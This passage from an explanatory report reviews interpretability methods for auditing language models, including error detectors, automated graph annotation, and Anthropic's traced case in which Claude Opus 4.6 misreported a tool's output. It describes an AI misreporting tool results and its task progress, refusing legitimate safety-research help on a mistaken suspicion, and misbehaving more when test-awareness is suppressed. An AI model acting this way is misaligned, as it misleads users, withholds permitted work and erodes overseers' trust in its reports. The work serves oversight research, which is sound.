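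CRV would also raise many false alarms. To catch 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps, it had to flag 37% of the correct ones. With errors in 1.2% of steps, a reviewer who read only the flagged steps out of 10,000 would find 114 of the 120 errors but would also have to read about 3,660 correct steps. On GSM8K, catching 95% of the errors meant flagging 80% of the correct steps.

### How much the tracing contributed

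CRV's edges and influence scores require tracing, but some of its other statistics don't. The next token's probability comes from the model's output, and feature activations come from running the transcoders.

When the team removed the shape statistics, the arithmetic score fell only from 92.5 to 90.9. Removing the node measures lowered it to 88.3, but that group mixes activations with influence scores. The groups also overlap, so the loss from removing one understates how useful that group could be alone. The results show that transcoder-based measurements help to find errors, but not how much of the improvement comes from tracing the connections. Training a classifier only on which features were active and how strongly would settle that question.

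### Unfamiliar problems

CRV usually did much worse on a kind of problem it hadn't trained on. After training on arithmetic, it scored 57.0 on GSM8K, below the 62.6 of the best output-based method. After training on true-or-false problems, it scored 44.4 on GSM8K, slightly worse than guessing. It beat the methods that need less compute in one case, scoring 61.6 on true-or-false problems after training on arithmetic.

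Training on all three datasets together restored most of the performance, with scores of 65.2 on true-or-false problems, 90.5 on arithmetic and 70.6 on GSM8K. One classifier can therefore learn several kinds of error, but it needs examples of each. This is a serious limitation for auditors, who may not know what kind of bad reasoning to expect.

### Correcting a wrong step

Zhao and colleagues also used CRV to correct individual errors. Given the expression 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly found that 5 + 9 = 14 but multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding 7. CRV flagged the step, and the classifier's most important statistics indicated an unusually active feature in a late layer, which the team traced to a last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When they reran the model with this feature held at zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147.

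In a second case, the model treated the minus sign in −(5 + (4 × 9)) as "subtract from −1" and answered −42. Strengthening a multiplication feature made it multiply 41 by −1 instead, giving −41.

These interventions show that the features can change which operation the model performs, but not that the statistical pattern CRV detects causes errors in general. A last-layer multiplication feature would be expected to promote multiplication whether or not multiplying is a mistake. The two cases also don't establish how often such interventions succeed. A stronger test would intervene on a random sample of flagged steps, make equally strong changes to other features as a control, and check how often the same intervention introduces errors into correct steps.

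The first case also shows how an error differs from unfaithful reasoning. The model wrote that it was multiplying, and the intervention suggests that it was. This step should trigger a perfect detector of errors but not a perfect detector of unfaithful reasoning.

### Wrong answers from retrieved documents

Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, applied a similar approach to questions that a model answers using retrieved documents. They combined the features at each token into a single node, so their graphs show which words influenced which, but not which concepts carried that influence. For each of three question sets, they built graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

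Graphs of correct answers had longer paths, denser connections and less concentration around a single node. These differences could partly reflect the questions or the length of the answers, because a longer answer gives a path more tokens to pass through. Comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question, with similar lengths, would be more convincing.

A classifier trained on the graphs improved accuracy by an average of 11.53% over asking the same model whether its answer was right. The classifier learned from 500 labelled graphs per question set, whereas the model had no training for that task. Guo and colleagues call the wrong answers "unfaithful". But their labels record only whether another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, judged the answer correct, so the classifier is another error detector.

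The graphs also suggested that the model made mistakes when it relied on the retrieved text before it had properly processed the question. The team increased the model's attention to the question, and accuracy on 667 questions with both helpful and distracting documents rose from 56.5% to 61.6% (about 34 more correct answers). This supports the diagnosis, though an instruction to reread the question might have helped too.

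### Measuring a mismatch between text and computation

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (May 2026) presents CIE-Scorer, a method meant to detect unfaithful reasoning. It compares a description of each response based on attribution graphs with one based on the written sentences.

Tracing every token would take a lot of compute, so the software selects a few from each sentence. It first drops the tokens the model was most certain about. It then replaces each remaining token with an alternative, lets the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measures how much the meaning and the model's next predictions change. It takes the features for the sentence's graph from the tokens with the largest effects, weighted by the model's uncertainty, and traces the graph back from the last of these tokens.

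A neural network turns each sentence's graph into a vector. For the written side, the software averages the model's activations over the sentence at one middle layer, and another small network converts the result into a vector of the same size. Each side then becomes a new graph whose nodes are whole sentences, with edges between neighbouring sentences and between those with similar vectors. The score is the distance between the two graphs:

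D = min over π of Σ [α(A(i,j) − B(k,l))² + (1 − α)‖x(i) − y(k)‖²] π(i,k) π(j,l)

Here x(i) and y(k) are the vectors for written sentence i and traced sentence k, and A and B contain the edge weights of the written and traced graphs. The matching π sets how much of each written sentence to pair with each traced one, and α sets how much the edges count compared with the vectors. The distance is small if the sentences can be paired so that their vectors and connections are similar. CIE-Scorer labels a response unfaithful if the distance exceeds a threshold.

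Both sides of this comparison come from the model's activations, so it doesn't directly compare what the model wrote with what it computed. The networks also learn to make the distance small for responses labelled faithful and large for those labelled unfaithful, so they can use any difference that separates the labels. To check whether the traced computation matters, the researchers could pair each response with graphs from a different response and retrain the detector. If the detector still worked, it wouldn't be measuring agreement between text and computation.

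### Results against a model that reads the text

The labels come from *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which collected over 1,000 responses from four models to 378 questions on logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine. CIE-Scorer used the responses from Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged responses that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful responses that the method flags.

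| Dataset | CIE-Scorer | Best cheaper baseline in the CIE-Scorer paper | Faithful-Judge in FaithCoT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicQA | 60.8 | 59.4 | 77.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 71.5 | 67.3 | 69.7 |
| AQuA | 72.8 | 70.3 | 67.8 |
| HLE-Bio | 79.7 | 76.2 | 79.2 |

CIE-Scorer beats the best baseline that uses less compute in its paper by 1.4 to 4.2 points. That comparison leaves out Faithful-Judge, a language model that reads the whole response and decides whether it is faithful. Faithful-Judge averages 73.6 across the four datasets and CIE-Scorer averages 71.2, mostly because Faithful-Judge does much better on LogicQA. The judge included in the CIE-Scorer paper has the same four F1 scores that FaithCoT-Bench reports for Step-Judge, which penalises mistakes in individual steps and so partly measures correctness.

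Even this comparison is approximate. Each dataset has at most 100 questions, and CIE-Scorer needs some of them for training and for setting its threshold, so the two methods were probably not tested on exactly the same responses. A lead of a few points could reflect only a handful of answers. The scores are also hard to reconcile with the benchmark's own figures. Shen and colleagues labelled 22% of Llama's AQuA responses unfaithful, but an accuracy of 77.0% with an ordinary F1 score of 72.8 is possible only if at least 31% of the test responses are unfaithful. The test sample may have had a different mix, or the F1 score may be an average over both labels.

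### What the labels measure

Shen and colleagues define a faithful response as one that reflects the model's internal reasoning, but they treat that reasoning as unobservable and rely on signs in the text instead. Two annotators looked for signs such as skipped steps, unexplained reversals and explanations that discuss only the favoured answer.

The labels aren't simply a record of which answers were wrong:

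| Answer | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 605 | 185 | 23% |
| Wrong | 189 | 204 | 52% |

Wrong answers were more than twice as likely as correct ones to be labeled unfaithful, but nearly a third of all responses were either correct and unfaithful or wrong and faithful, so the annotators were judging something other than correctness. They agreed closely after discussing difficult cases and discarding those they couldn't resolve.

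Agreement between readers doesn't show that they identified the model's computation. A model may leave out a step because it did the step internally, which makes its written account incomplete but not necessarily false. In one example from the benchmark, a model correctly answered whether "coma" was originally an acronym, writing that the word comes from Greek and therefore didn't stand for anything. The annotators marked the response unfaithful for overturning earlier reasoning without explanation, although the argument reads as fairly consistent. Whether or not they were right, the text can't show how the model chose its answer.

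Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 and its false check of the cosine are the clearest traced examples of unfaithful reasoning. Both would probably pass this kind of inspection, because they look like orderly reasoning.

The labels are therefore a proxy for faithfulness that favours text-based methods. The text contains everything the annotators used, so a good enough reader could reproduce their decisions without looking inside the model. If tracing revealed that a response that read well gave a false account of the model's reasoning, the benchmark would count the discovery as an error. The score would measure how well a detector predicts people's judgments of explanations, so a detector that scored poorly might still be able to detect unfaithful reasoning.

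The hint experiments offer a better starting point. Researchers could collect responses in which changing a hint changes the answer but the text never mentions the hint, along with responses in which the hint had no effect. An experiment on the model would then supply the labels, and researchers could compare a graph-based detector with a judge that reads the same responses. This would test only for influences that researchers had planted, so a detector that did well might still miss an unexpected one. Shen and colleagues plan to use circuit analysis, among other methods, to investigate whether their textual signs match the model's actual decisions.

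### Computing cost and larger models

CRV requires "orders of magnitude" more computation than output-based and activation-based methods, according to Zhao and colleagues, who present it as a scientific tool rather than a practical checker. They trained the transcoders on 32 high-end processors but give no running time per step. The CIE-Scorer paper reports that its method used about half of CRV's peak memory and 47% to 68% less running time on the two datasets where CRV could run. On the other two, CRV ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte processor. The paper doesn't compare the computing resources CIE-Scorer needs with those a language model needs to read the response, which is the comparison a developer would need. In their main results, Guo and colleagues don't report the computing resources needed to build their graphs.

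All three detectors were tested only on Llama models with about 8 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues found similar differences between correct and incorrect answers in Qwen 3 8B, which is some evidence that the patterns aren't limited to one model family. Zhao and colleagues avoided models trained to reason at length, because searching and backtracking would make individual steps harder to study. Frontier models do reason this way, and each would need its own transcoders, which only someone with access to its weights could train.

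Better models could also raise the ratio of false alarms to real errors. CRV's arithmetic results imply about 32 false alarms for every real error. If a stronger model made mistakes in 0.1% of its steps and the detection rates stayed the same, there would be about 390 for every real error.

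## The labour of tracing and attempts to automate it

A classifier such as CRV can process thousands of graphs, but it returns a score instead of an explanation. To get an explanation, someone has to read the graph, which takes long enough to limit what an audit can use tracing for.

Attribution graphs take longer to interpret than to build. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, builds one for a short prompt in a few seconds. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that a trained reader can sometimes spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours. Interventions take more time. These estimates are for informative graphs, and only about a quarter of the prompts they tried gave satisfying insight. If the failures took as long as the successes, each satisfying explanation would take four to eight hours.

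The blind audit of the model with a planted objective took tens of researcher-hours. In 40 hours, a team could read 20 to 40 graphs, of which about five to ten would probably be informative, but it would have no time left for interventions. A 300-token reply has 300 possible graphs, so the team would have to choose its prompts and tokens well. A team that doesn't know what is wrong with the model has little to guide that choice. The investigators who traced refusals and hidden objectives by hand started from replies they already had a reason to explain.

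Lindsey and colleagues argue that tracing can still save time, because the alternative is to guess at mechanisms and design an experiment to test each guess. This is a good argument when an auditor has one strange reply to explain, but it doesn't help an auditor who has 1,000 ordinary replies and no idea which matter, because reading one graph for each would take between six months and a year.

### Grouping neurons by their causes and effects

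Much of the time spent reading a graph goes into labelling features and merging them into supernodes. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates both steps, and traces MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. The same group had reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that circuits are as sparse in neurons as in sparse autoencoder features. If so, auditors would not need to train a transcoder for every model.

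Labels based on the texts that most activate a feature can miss causes and effects further away in the text. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activity only in the first three layers. ADAG therefore gives each neuron a profile with two lists of numbers for each prompt:

input(i) = x(i) × ∂a/∂x(i)

output(j) = a × ∂y(j)/∂a

Here, a is the neuron's activation, x(i) is the model's initial representation of token i, and y(j) is the logit of candidate output j. A derivative measures how much one quantity changes when another changes slightly. The first list shows which words made the neuron active, and the second shows which outputs the neuron made more or less likely.

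To group the neurons, the software measures how similar two neurons' input lists are (p) and how similar their output lists are (q), counting negative similarities as zero. It combines the two as 2pq/(p + q). Suppose two neurons respond to nearly the same words, so p is 0.9, but have different effects, so q is 0.1. Their average similarity would be 0.5, but the formula gives 0.18, so the software will probably keep them apart. This helps in safety work, where one neuron might respond to a dangerous request by promoting a refusal and another by promoting an answer. If they were in the same group, their effects would partly cancel out when researchers steered it. The software averages the similarities over many related prompts and divides the neurons into as many groups as the researchers choose.

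One language model then proposes a description of each group, and another tries to predict the group's numbers from the description alone. The better the predictions match the real numbers, the higher the description scores. On eight groups that people had made for the Dallas prompt, the model's descriptions of inputs scored an average of 0.77, and a human expert's scored 0.78. For descriptions of outputs, the model averaged 0.81 and the expert 0.65. The model had an advantage because it made 20 attempts at each description and kept the one that scored best.

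ADAG also found a "Dallas Texas" group without human help, and switching it off lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%. For the addition problem 18 + 24, however, neither switching off nor doubling any single group changed the model's top answer. An automated test that tries one group at a time could therefore miss a computation that several groups share.

### A case of harmful medical advice

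Arora and colleagues also applied ADAG to a safety failure. In earlier work at Transluce, their research organisation, an automatic search had found a prompt that sometimes made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct give dangerous advice about taking medicines. The same work tested about 150 rewordings of the prompt, which produced harmful advice at rates from 0% to 88.5%.

ADAG traced the model on all the rewordings, at the last token before its reply, and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. The team then switched off each group or doubled its activations on the original prompt, generating 50 replies each time. A Claude model judged which replies were harmful. Without this steering, 28% were harmful. The table shows six of the 20 groups.

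| ADAG's label for the group | Harmful replies with the group off | Harmful replies with the group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Safety refusal trigger | 28% | 66% |
| Advice safety refusal | 46% | 42% |

The first two results are strong evidence that these groups affect whether the model gives harmful advice. The first group, only 13 neurons, responds to the mention of the medicine and normally steers the model towards safety. The second responds to a scornful word in the user's message and has the opposite effect. With the first group off, 21% of replies were incoherent, compared with 5% normally, but that increase is far too small to explain the rise to 88%.

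Some of the other labels are misleading. Switching off "medication safety deflection" eliminated the harmful advice, and doubling the "safety refusal trigger" more than doubled the harmful advice. Both effects are the opposite of what a reader would expect from the labels alone.

The smaller effects are difficult to interpret because, for half of the 20 groups, the rate of harmful advice rose both when the team switched the group off and when it doubled it. Any disturbance might make this model less cautious, or the 50 unsteered replies might have been unusually safe by chance. Steering random groups of neurons of the same sizes would help to separate these explanations.

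Rewording the prompt had already shown, without any tracing, that its phrasing mattered. ADAG linked parts of the phrasing to small groups of neurons with opposing effects, which behavioural tests couldn't have done. But it started from a prompt already known to cause harm, so it explained a problem that another method had found.

### Having a language model read the graph

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tried a simpler approach on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. GPT-5 mini describes each transcoder feature based on five texts that activate the feature and the words the feature promotes or suppresses. GPT-5 mini then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches, and merges, renames or drops groups. This costs about five cents for a graph pruned to 40–80 features and about 60 cents for one with 585.

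Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model was given a group's description and had to pick out the one feature in ten that belonged to the group. It succeeded 66.6% of the time for the human groups and 80.8% for automatic groups of similar size. In the other test, it had to pick out the five texts in ten that activated the group's features, and it scored about 82% for both. The second test is probably the fairer comparison, because GPT-5 mini had formed the automatic groups from the feature descriptions, which favours them in a test that matches descriptions with each other. Both tests measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it plays the role in the computation that its name suggests.

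To gather evidence about the computation, the team used 100 prompts like the Dallas one. The pipeline found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97. In two of the other three, it missed features that were present, and in the third, the pruned graph had none. Suppressing the groups generally made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. This is a good result on a familiar task, but the instructions to GPT-5 mini gave "say California" as an example of a good group name, which may have helped with prompts about states. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show structure that researchers already knew about.

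The pipeline also makes little use of the graph. It uses influence to choose and rank features, but ignores the edges between them and their layers and positions. This makes it closer to a feature search filtered by influence than to tracing how one step leads to the next.

Probe prompting, which Giuseppe Birardi first posted in November 2025, gathers more evidence about each feature before grouping it. In the later version, described in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026), a language model writes four or five prompts related to the original, and fixed rules assign each feature a role based on where it is active. One feature was most active on "is" in the Dallas prompt. On the other prompts, it was active on various small words just before "capital", so the rules assigned it the role of promoting that word.

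Birardi and Paulo tested their groups by swapping one state for another, as Lindsey and colleagues had done with Texas and California. With Dallas as the target, the swap produced "Austin" for 40 of the 49 other states. It worked for 38 when people had made the target groups and for none when the features were random. The success rate was 72.8% over all pairs of states, but 18.9% when the task was to name the painter of a picture. Automatic groups that work well on one subject may therefore fail on another, and an audit would involve many subjects.

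### Screening 1,000 graphs

At a few cents per graph, an auditor can trace many prompts instead of having to choose a handful in advance. Patel and colleagues traced 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, each one or two sentences long and cut off partway through. After the pipeline annotated the graphs, GPT-5.4 rated each for hidden intermediate steps, competing answers, abstract concepts, unexpected mechanisms and anything else of interest. The team used the ratings to choose ten graphs to read, and found two of them interesting.

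In the first, the passage described a highway leaving a city and beginning to follow "the North". The model's next word was "Fork". Many influential features concerned rivers, although the passage hadn't mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues suggest that the model was planning ahead. But "follow the North" may simply have brought rivers to mind, because many rivers have a North Fork. Researchers could test whether the river features influenced the later words, as the "rabbit" features did in the couplet, by suppressing them and checking whether the model still named a river.

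The second passage said that a film had won the Academy Award for Best, and the model continued with "Animated". The graph contained separate groups for animation, documentaries and other award categories, which suggests that the model was promoting several possible answers at once.

These are reasonable finds for about $50 of annotation, but neither involves a safety problem, and the trial wasn't designed to find one. None of the judge's criteria mentioned deception, hidden goals or harm. The team had also kept only passages where the model's top prediction for the next word was correct, but an auditor would be at least as interested in its mistakes. Estimating how many interesting graphs the screen missed would require reading some of the other 990.

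### Whether screening could find an unknown problem

Nobody has yet shown that tracing by hand can discover an unknown problem in a blind audit. Screening has a better chance in one respect, because it can cover replies that nobody suspects. The altered Haiku model's list of law schools is a favourable example, because a group labelled "reward-model biases" has no obvious reason to appear in that graph, and a judge looking for hidden goals should flag it. Feature search could find the same group, as it did in the blind audit. The graph would help by ranking features by influence, so the auditor would be less likely to waste time on an active feature with little effect, such as "deception" in the train example.

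However, the pipeline as Patel and colleagues built it might well discard this evidence. They instructed GPT-5 mini to leave out features with no meaningful connection to the prompt or the answer, which makes a graph easier to read. But features that reflect a hidden objective are likely to look irrelevant in this way. Heavy pruning carries a similar risk. In the soup example, the reward-model features contributed only weakly to "chocolate" and could have fallen below the cut-off. An audit would need a pipeline that highlights influential features that don't fit the topic.

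An automated pipeline can also make a poor graph look informative by producing neatly named groups even when error nodes hide the important steps. GPT-5.4 judged the Wikipedia graphs from group names and feature descriptions, without seeing the edges, so it could not check whether one concept led to another. A wrong feature description would also carry through to the group's name and the judge's rating. With a description as misleading as "medication safety deflection", the judge might mistake the source of a problem for a safeguard.

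False alarms would still leave auditors with much of the labour. Annotating 100,000 graphs at five cents each would cost $5,000. If the judge flagged 1% of them, as in the Wikipedia trial, auditors would have 1,000 graphs to read, which would take one person six months to a year. They could save most of this time by testing each flag with a few altered prompts before reading its graph, much as AI auditing agents already follow up leads without graphs.

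Researchers could test these methods on a model deliberately given a hidden objective. They could mix its replies into a much larger set of ordinary ones, without telling the screen's designers what the objective is, and count how many flagged graphs an auditor has to read before finding it. A second team could work from a ranked list of the features active in the same replies instead of graphs. If that team found the objective just as quickly, the graphs' edges would have added nothing to the search.

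## The traced tool-result case in Claude Opus 4.6's pre-release investigation

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a pre-release case in which a tool returned 492 but the model reported that it had returned 491. Features for deception were active, so the researchers suspected that the model was lying. An attribution graph traced 491 to an answer the model had worked out before it called the tool, but the graph did not explain why the model left the false report uncorrected.

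### A false report of a tool's output

In automated audits, where one language model tests another over many conversations, Opus 4.6 had sometimes claimed that a tool returned the expected result when the actual result was inaccurate or surprising. In the case that Anthropic traced, a user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a tool that runs code. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492.

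The user therefore received the right number but a false account of where it came from. This could still do harm, because someone who asks for a tool's result may want to check the model's own arithmetic, and the reply hid that the tool was faulty. On a harder problem, the model could replace a correct tool result with its own mistake in the same way.

A feature search found features related to bugs and deception. As in the invented train example, the presence of these features didn't show that they had affected the answer, so the researchers built an attribution graph.

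### Graphs built from crosscoder features

The graph used features from a crosscoder instead of a transcoder. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder but describes activations at many layers at once, so one feature can represent a concept that persists across layers. Anthropic used "weakly causal" crosscoders, which presumably means a feature detected at one layer helps reconstruct only that layer and later ones.

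The tracing method came from Kamath and colleagues, who developed it to explain attention. In a transcoder graph, information can travel between distant layers through chains of attention heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers between the two features. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by placing features at every layer and tracing only between neighbouring layers. Each edge then has a part carried by attention, a part that passes through the MLP and a part that goes straight to the next layer. A single attention head *h* contributes

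c(h) = a(s) × a(t) × w(h) × p(h)

where a(s) and a(t) are the activations of the source and target features, w(h) is how well the information copied by the head matches the target feature, and p(h) is how much the head attends to the source's position.

This is useful when two conflicting numbers appear at different places in a conversation. If a head's attention is 0.5 on the user's question and 0.3 on the tool result, then, all else being equal, the number in the question gets about 1.7 times as much support as the one in the tool result.

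Effects through the MLPs are not linear in this method, so testing the graph by intervention is even more important than it is for a transcoder graph.

### Where 491 came from

The graph contained two competing paths. In the first, the model attended to the tool result, where an "ends in 92" feature was active, and this promoted 492. In the second, it attended to the user's message, where an "ends in 91" feature was already active before the tool call. The second path was stronger, so the model wrote 491. Anthropic concluded that the model had relied on its earlier computation and had not substituted the number to deceive.

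The graph supports the first part of that conclusion better than the second. If the model were deliberately hiding the tool's error, its own earlier answer would still be the most obvious source for 491. To tell the two explanations apart, an investigator would need to know why the model attended more to the earlier answer. In the harm-pressure experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a "refuse and redirect" feature changed the answer by altering attention. A feature for concealing a discrepancy could do the same here, and the path to the output would look the same in either case. The published account names no features that directed attention in this case, although the method can identify them.

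The timing of the deception features is separate evidence against intent. In the examples Anthropic describes, they were active after the model had written 491. A model computes activations at a token only after that token is in place, so these activations can't have influenced the choice of number. Feature search could have shown this without a graph if the researchers had checked where the features were active. However, feature search couldn't rule out an earlier motive that the features failed to capture. The sparse autoencoder covered only one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model.

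The graph's main contribution was therefore a specific alternative explanation to deception. Outsiders can't easily judge how complete that explanation is, because Anthropic published a schematic instead of the full graph, and the schematic doesn't show how much of the influence on the answer came from error nodes.

### Signs of deception after the answer

After the model wrote 491, features for deception, false information and deliberate errors became active. Anthropic then used two other methods to test whether the model had detected the mismatch.

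The first was an activation oracle, which described the token after "491" as part of an attempt to give "a subtly wrong answer". This gets an important detail wrong, because 491 was the right answer to the problem and was false only as a report of what the tool had returned. The oracle seems to have picked up the theme of a misleading reply without identifying what was misleading about it.

The researchers also let the model write the user's next message, and it produced doubts such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" This suggests that the model could detect the mismatch, but it might have noticed only while writing that message, when it had the whole conversation to draw on. Comparing these messages with ones written after an accurate report would show whether the model expressed doubt more often when the numbers disagreed.

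On this evidence, the model probably represented the report as false soon after making it, but that doesn't require a plan to deceive. Kamath and colleagues found attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that respond to mismatches, such as the one between 18 + 6 and a stated total of 23, but no clear sign that the model first calculated the sum and then compared it with the total. A similar check in Opus 4.6 could activate features for false information as soon as 491 appeared in a conversation that already contained 492.

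But the model could still have corrected itself after writing the number. As in the train example, only a graph for a later token could explain why it didn't. The deception features came too late to affect the number, but they might have affected whether the model corrected it.

### The later account

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the case in May 2026 and disclosed a detail that the system card's discussion leaves out. In the system prompt, which contains standing instructions to the model, the developer stated that tool outputs were hidden from the user for security reasons and told the model to report results accurately. The model could therefore misreport the output without the user seeing the original, which makes the suspicion of concealment more reasonable than it appears from the system card.

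The two accounts also give the graph different roles. In the system card, feature search raised the suspicion of deception, and the graph then revealed the more innocent explanation. In the later paper, natural language autoencoders suggested that the model had calculated 491 in advance and returned to that answer, and the graph corroborated this. If the later paper has the order right, researchers used tracing to test an explanation they already had from another tool.

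The readings of deception in the two accounts probably aren't independent. The system card's "activation oracle" wrote free-form descriptions instead of answering questions, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they first investigated this case during the same pre-release audit, so the oracle may well have been an early natural language autoencoder. The later paper reports references to deception only at the token for the misreported answer. The team's rule is to trust a claim more when it recurs across several tokens, so this reading would be weak evidence without the sparse autoencoder features that support it.

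Neither account reports an intervention to confirm the graph. The obvious experiment would be to replace the "ends in 91" feature on the user's question with an "ends in 95" feature. If the graph is right, the model should tend to report 495. Suppressing the deception features after the answer would show whether the model became more likely to disclose that the tool had returned 492.

### Tests that need no graph

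Several behavioural tests could also have helped to separate a stale answer from deliberate concealment.

| Test | Prediction if the earlier answer simply won | Prediction if the model was hiding the tool's error |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model that the user can see the tool's output | It misreports about as often as before | It misreports less often |
| Ask afterwards for the exact number the tool returned | It usually says 492 | It often repeats 491 |
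| Have a tool return two unpredictable values in turn, and ask for the second | It may sometimes give the first value | It gives the second, because there is no error to hide |

The first test is the most direct because its system prompt says the opposite of the original. A large drop in false reports would be hard to explain unless the model were somewhat sensitive to being caught, although the new wording might also draw its attention to the tool result. The third test is for a more general weakness, in which earlier numbers override later ones. A model could pass this test and still rely too much on its own arithmetic.

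Investigators could also put the problem's numbers in a file that only the tool can read. The model would then have no earlier answer to return to, and both explanations predict that it would report 492. If it reported a different number, that would be evidence against both explanations.

These tests could also show how common the problem is. Neither account gives the rate at which the model replaced 492 with 491. Anthropic did measure a broader problem, the model misrepresenting how much of a task it had completed. This was more common with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5 in conversations that users had rated or classifiers had flagged, but less common when both models answered prompts that had led older Claude models to do it.

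The graph or the autoencoder texts helped suggest the stale answer, but an investigator could reasonably have guessed that the model had done the sum itself, because 491 was the right answer to a simple problem. The case is good evidence that a list of active features can mislead, but weaker evidence that only tracing could have corrected the mistake.

### Investigations that relied on other tools

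Anthropic used feature search, oracles and steering in most of the other investigations in the system card. For example, the researchers didn't report a graph for early versions of Opus 4.6 that answered English prompts in other languages. In one case, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka late at night, and the model replied in Russian. A feature for Russia became active before the word "vodka", and the oracle described the text as probably translated from Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian.

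That change to the prompt ruled out the most obvious cue. The researchers also searched the oracle's descriptions of five conversations, each with a different language switch, and found that the model represented the language it would switch to long before using it. An attribution graph could have shown whether this representation caused the switch.

The model's refusals to help with safety research also raised a question about its motives. On Anthropic's test, the refusal rate fell from about 60% in the Claude 4.5 models to 14% in Opus 4.6. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a similar drop on its own tasks, from 60% for Opus 4.5 to 26% for an early version of Opus 4.6. The researchers examined Opus 4.6's internal workings to explain the remaining refusals, so their analysis did not cause the drop.

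In one example, a user wanted help making safety tests more realistic so that a model couldn't recognise them as tests. Opus 4.6 refused, claiming this would undermine safety evaluations. Anthropic worried this odd justification might be a cover story. Features for harmful requests and deception were active on the user's message, before the model replied, which suggests it had mistaken the request for misuse. No new features for concealment appeared when it gave its reasons.

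As in the tool-result case, the researchers based much of their interpretation on when the features became active. They took deception features on the user's message to reflect the model's view of the request, and deception features after a false report to reflect its view of its own reply. This is sensible, but when a feature is active throughout, its timing can't show whether the model is thinking about the user's deception or its own. The evidence also doesn't establish that the harmful-request features caused the refusal. The earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku traced a path from harmful-request features to refusal and tested it by intervention. Suppressing the same features here, or removing the user's lengthy justifications from the prompt, would test the explanation.

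Feature search was better suited to detecting when the model suspected a test during training. One class of features was active for relevant reasons in about one in 1,000 reinforcement learning transcripts, and researchers used it to identify certain kinds of training task, such as impossible problems, where this happened. The model usually stated its suspicion in these cases, so the researchers could also have found many of them by reading its reasoning.

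The researchers then suppressed representations of being tested and repeated their behavioural audits. Suppressing one of the four directions moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions. Random directions had much smaller effects. In separate tests, rates of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime stayed near zero. Unlike the tool-result case, this experiment measured a causal effect across many conversations and included a control, but it did not show how suspicion leads to behaviour.

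Other uses were more exploratory. Researchers used the oracle to find traces of a fictional company from an earlier safety experiment in conversations where the model no longer mentioned it. They also compared features across stages of training and found that those for science-fiction AI became less active on tests of misbehaviour. These results can suggest what the model associates with a prompt, but they don't show that the association changes its reply.

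### A second traced case

The system card reports one other use of attribution graphs, on a problem that Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". During training, Opus 4.6 sometimes calculated one answer and repeatedly wrote another. In one transcript, it calculated a triangle's area as 24 square centimetres but kept writing 48. It wrote that it was typing the wrong number, but eventually gave 48 as its final answer.

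The researchers traced "48" to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model read the problem. An oracle's description of the problem also called 48 the standard answer. Anthropic concluded that the model had memorised the wrong answer, since a faulty label had led training to reward it for writing 48. As in the tool-result case, a number represented early in the conversation competed with one that appeared later, but here the early number was wrong.

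The faulty label makes this explanation more convincing than the graph could alone, because it is evidence from outside the model. It is also something the developer can correct. A behavioural test could strengthen the case further. If researchers changed the triangle so that its area was 30, a model that had memorised the answer might still give 48, whereas one that habitually doubled the result would give 60.

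Features for panic, frustration and embarrassment about errors were also active in some of these episodes. The panic feature was active in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes, including many long stretches of reasoning with no expressed distress. Anthropic discusses these findings as possible evidence about the model's welfare. It reports no graph linking the emotion features to the choice between 24 and 48, so these features may have been active during the conflict without affecting its outcome.

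### The release decision

Nothing in the published account suggests that the traced tool-result case changed the decision to release Opus 4.6. Anthropic chose the model's level of safeguards mainly from tests of dangerous capabilities and judgements by its staff. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for its safety policy made the final decision. The company says none of the increases in misaligned behaviour it observed were serious enough to affect its assessment of whether to deploy the model.

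The innocent explanation of 491 may have contributed to that judgement, but Anthropic doesn't say so. Its summary of findings still lists falsified tool results as "locally deceptive behavior", a description that fits the signs that the model internally represented its report as false better than it fits the innocent explanation. The system card also describes no change to training that would stop the model from misreporting tool results.

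In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi argued that Anthropic's formal tests were no longer informative enough and that outside testers had only days to work. He thought the release was probably acceptable, but doubted that the same procedures would reveal a reason to stop a more dangerous model. The tool-result graph is weak evidence against that concern, because the researchers built it only after a behavioural audit had found the problem.

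## OpenAI's use of attribution to debug misaligned answers

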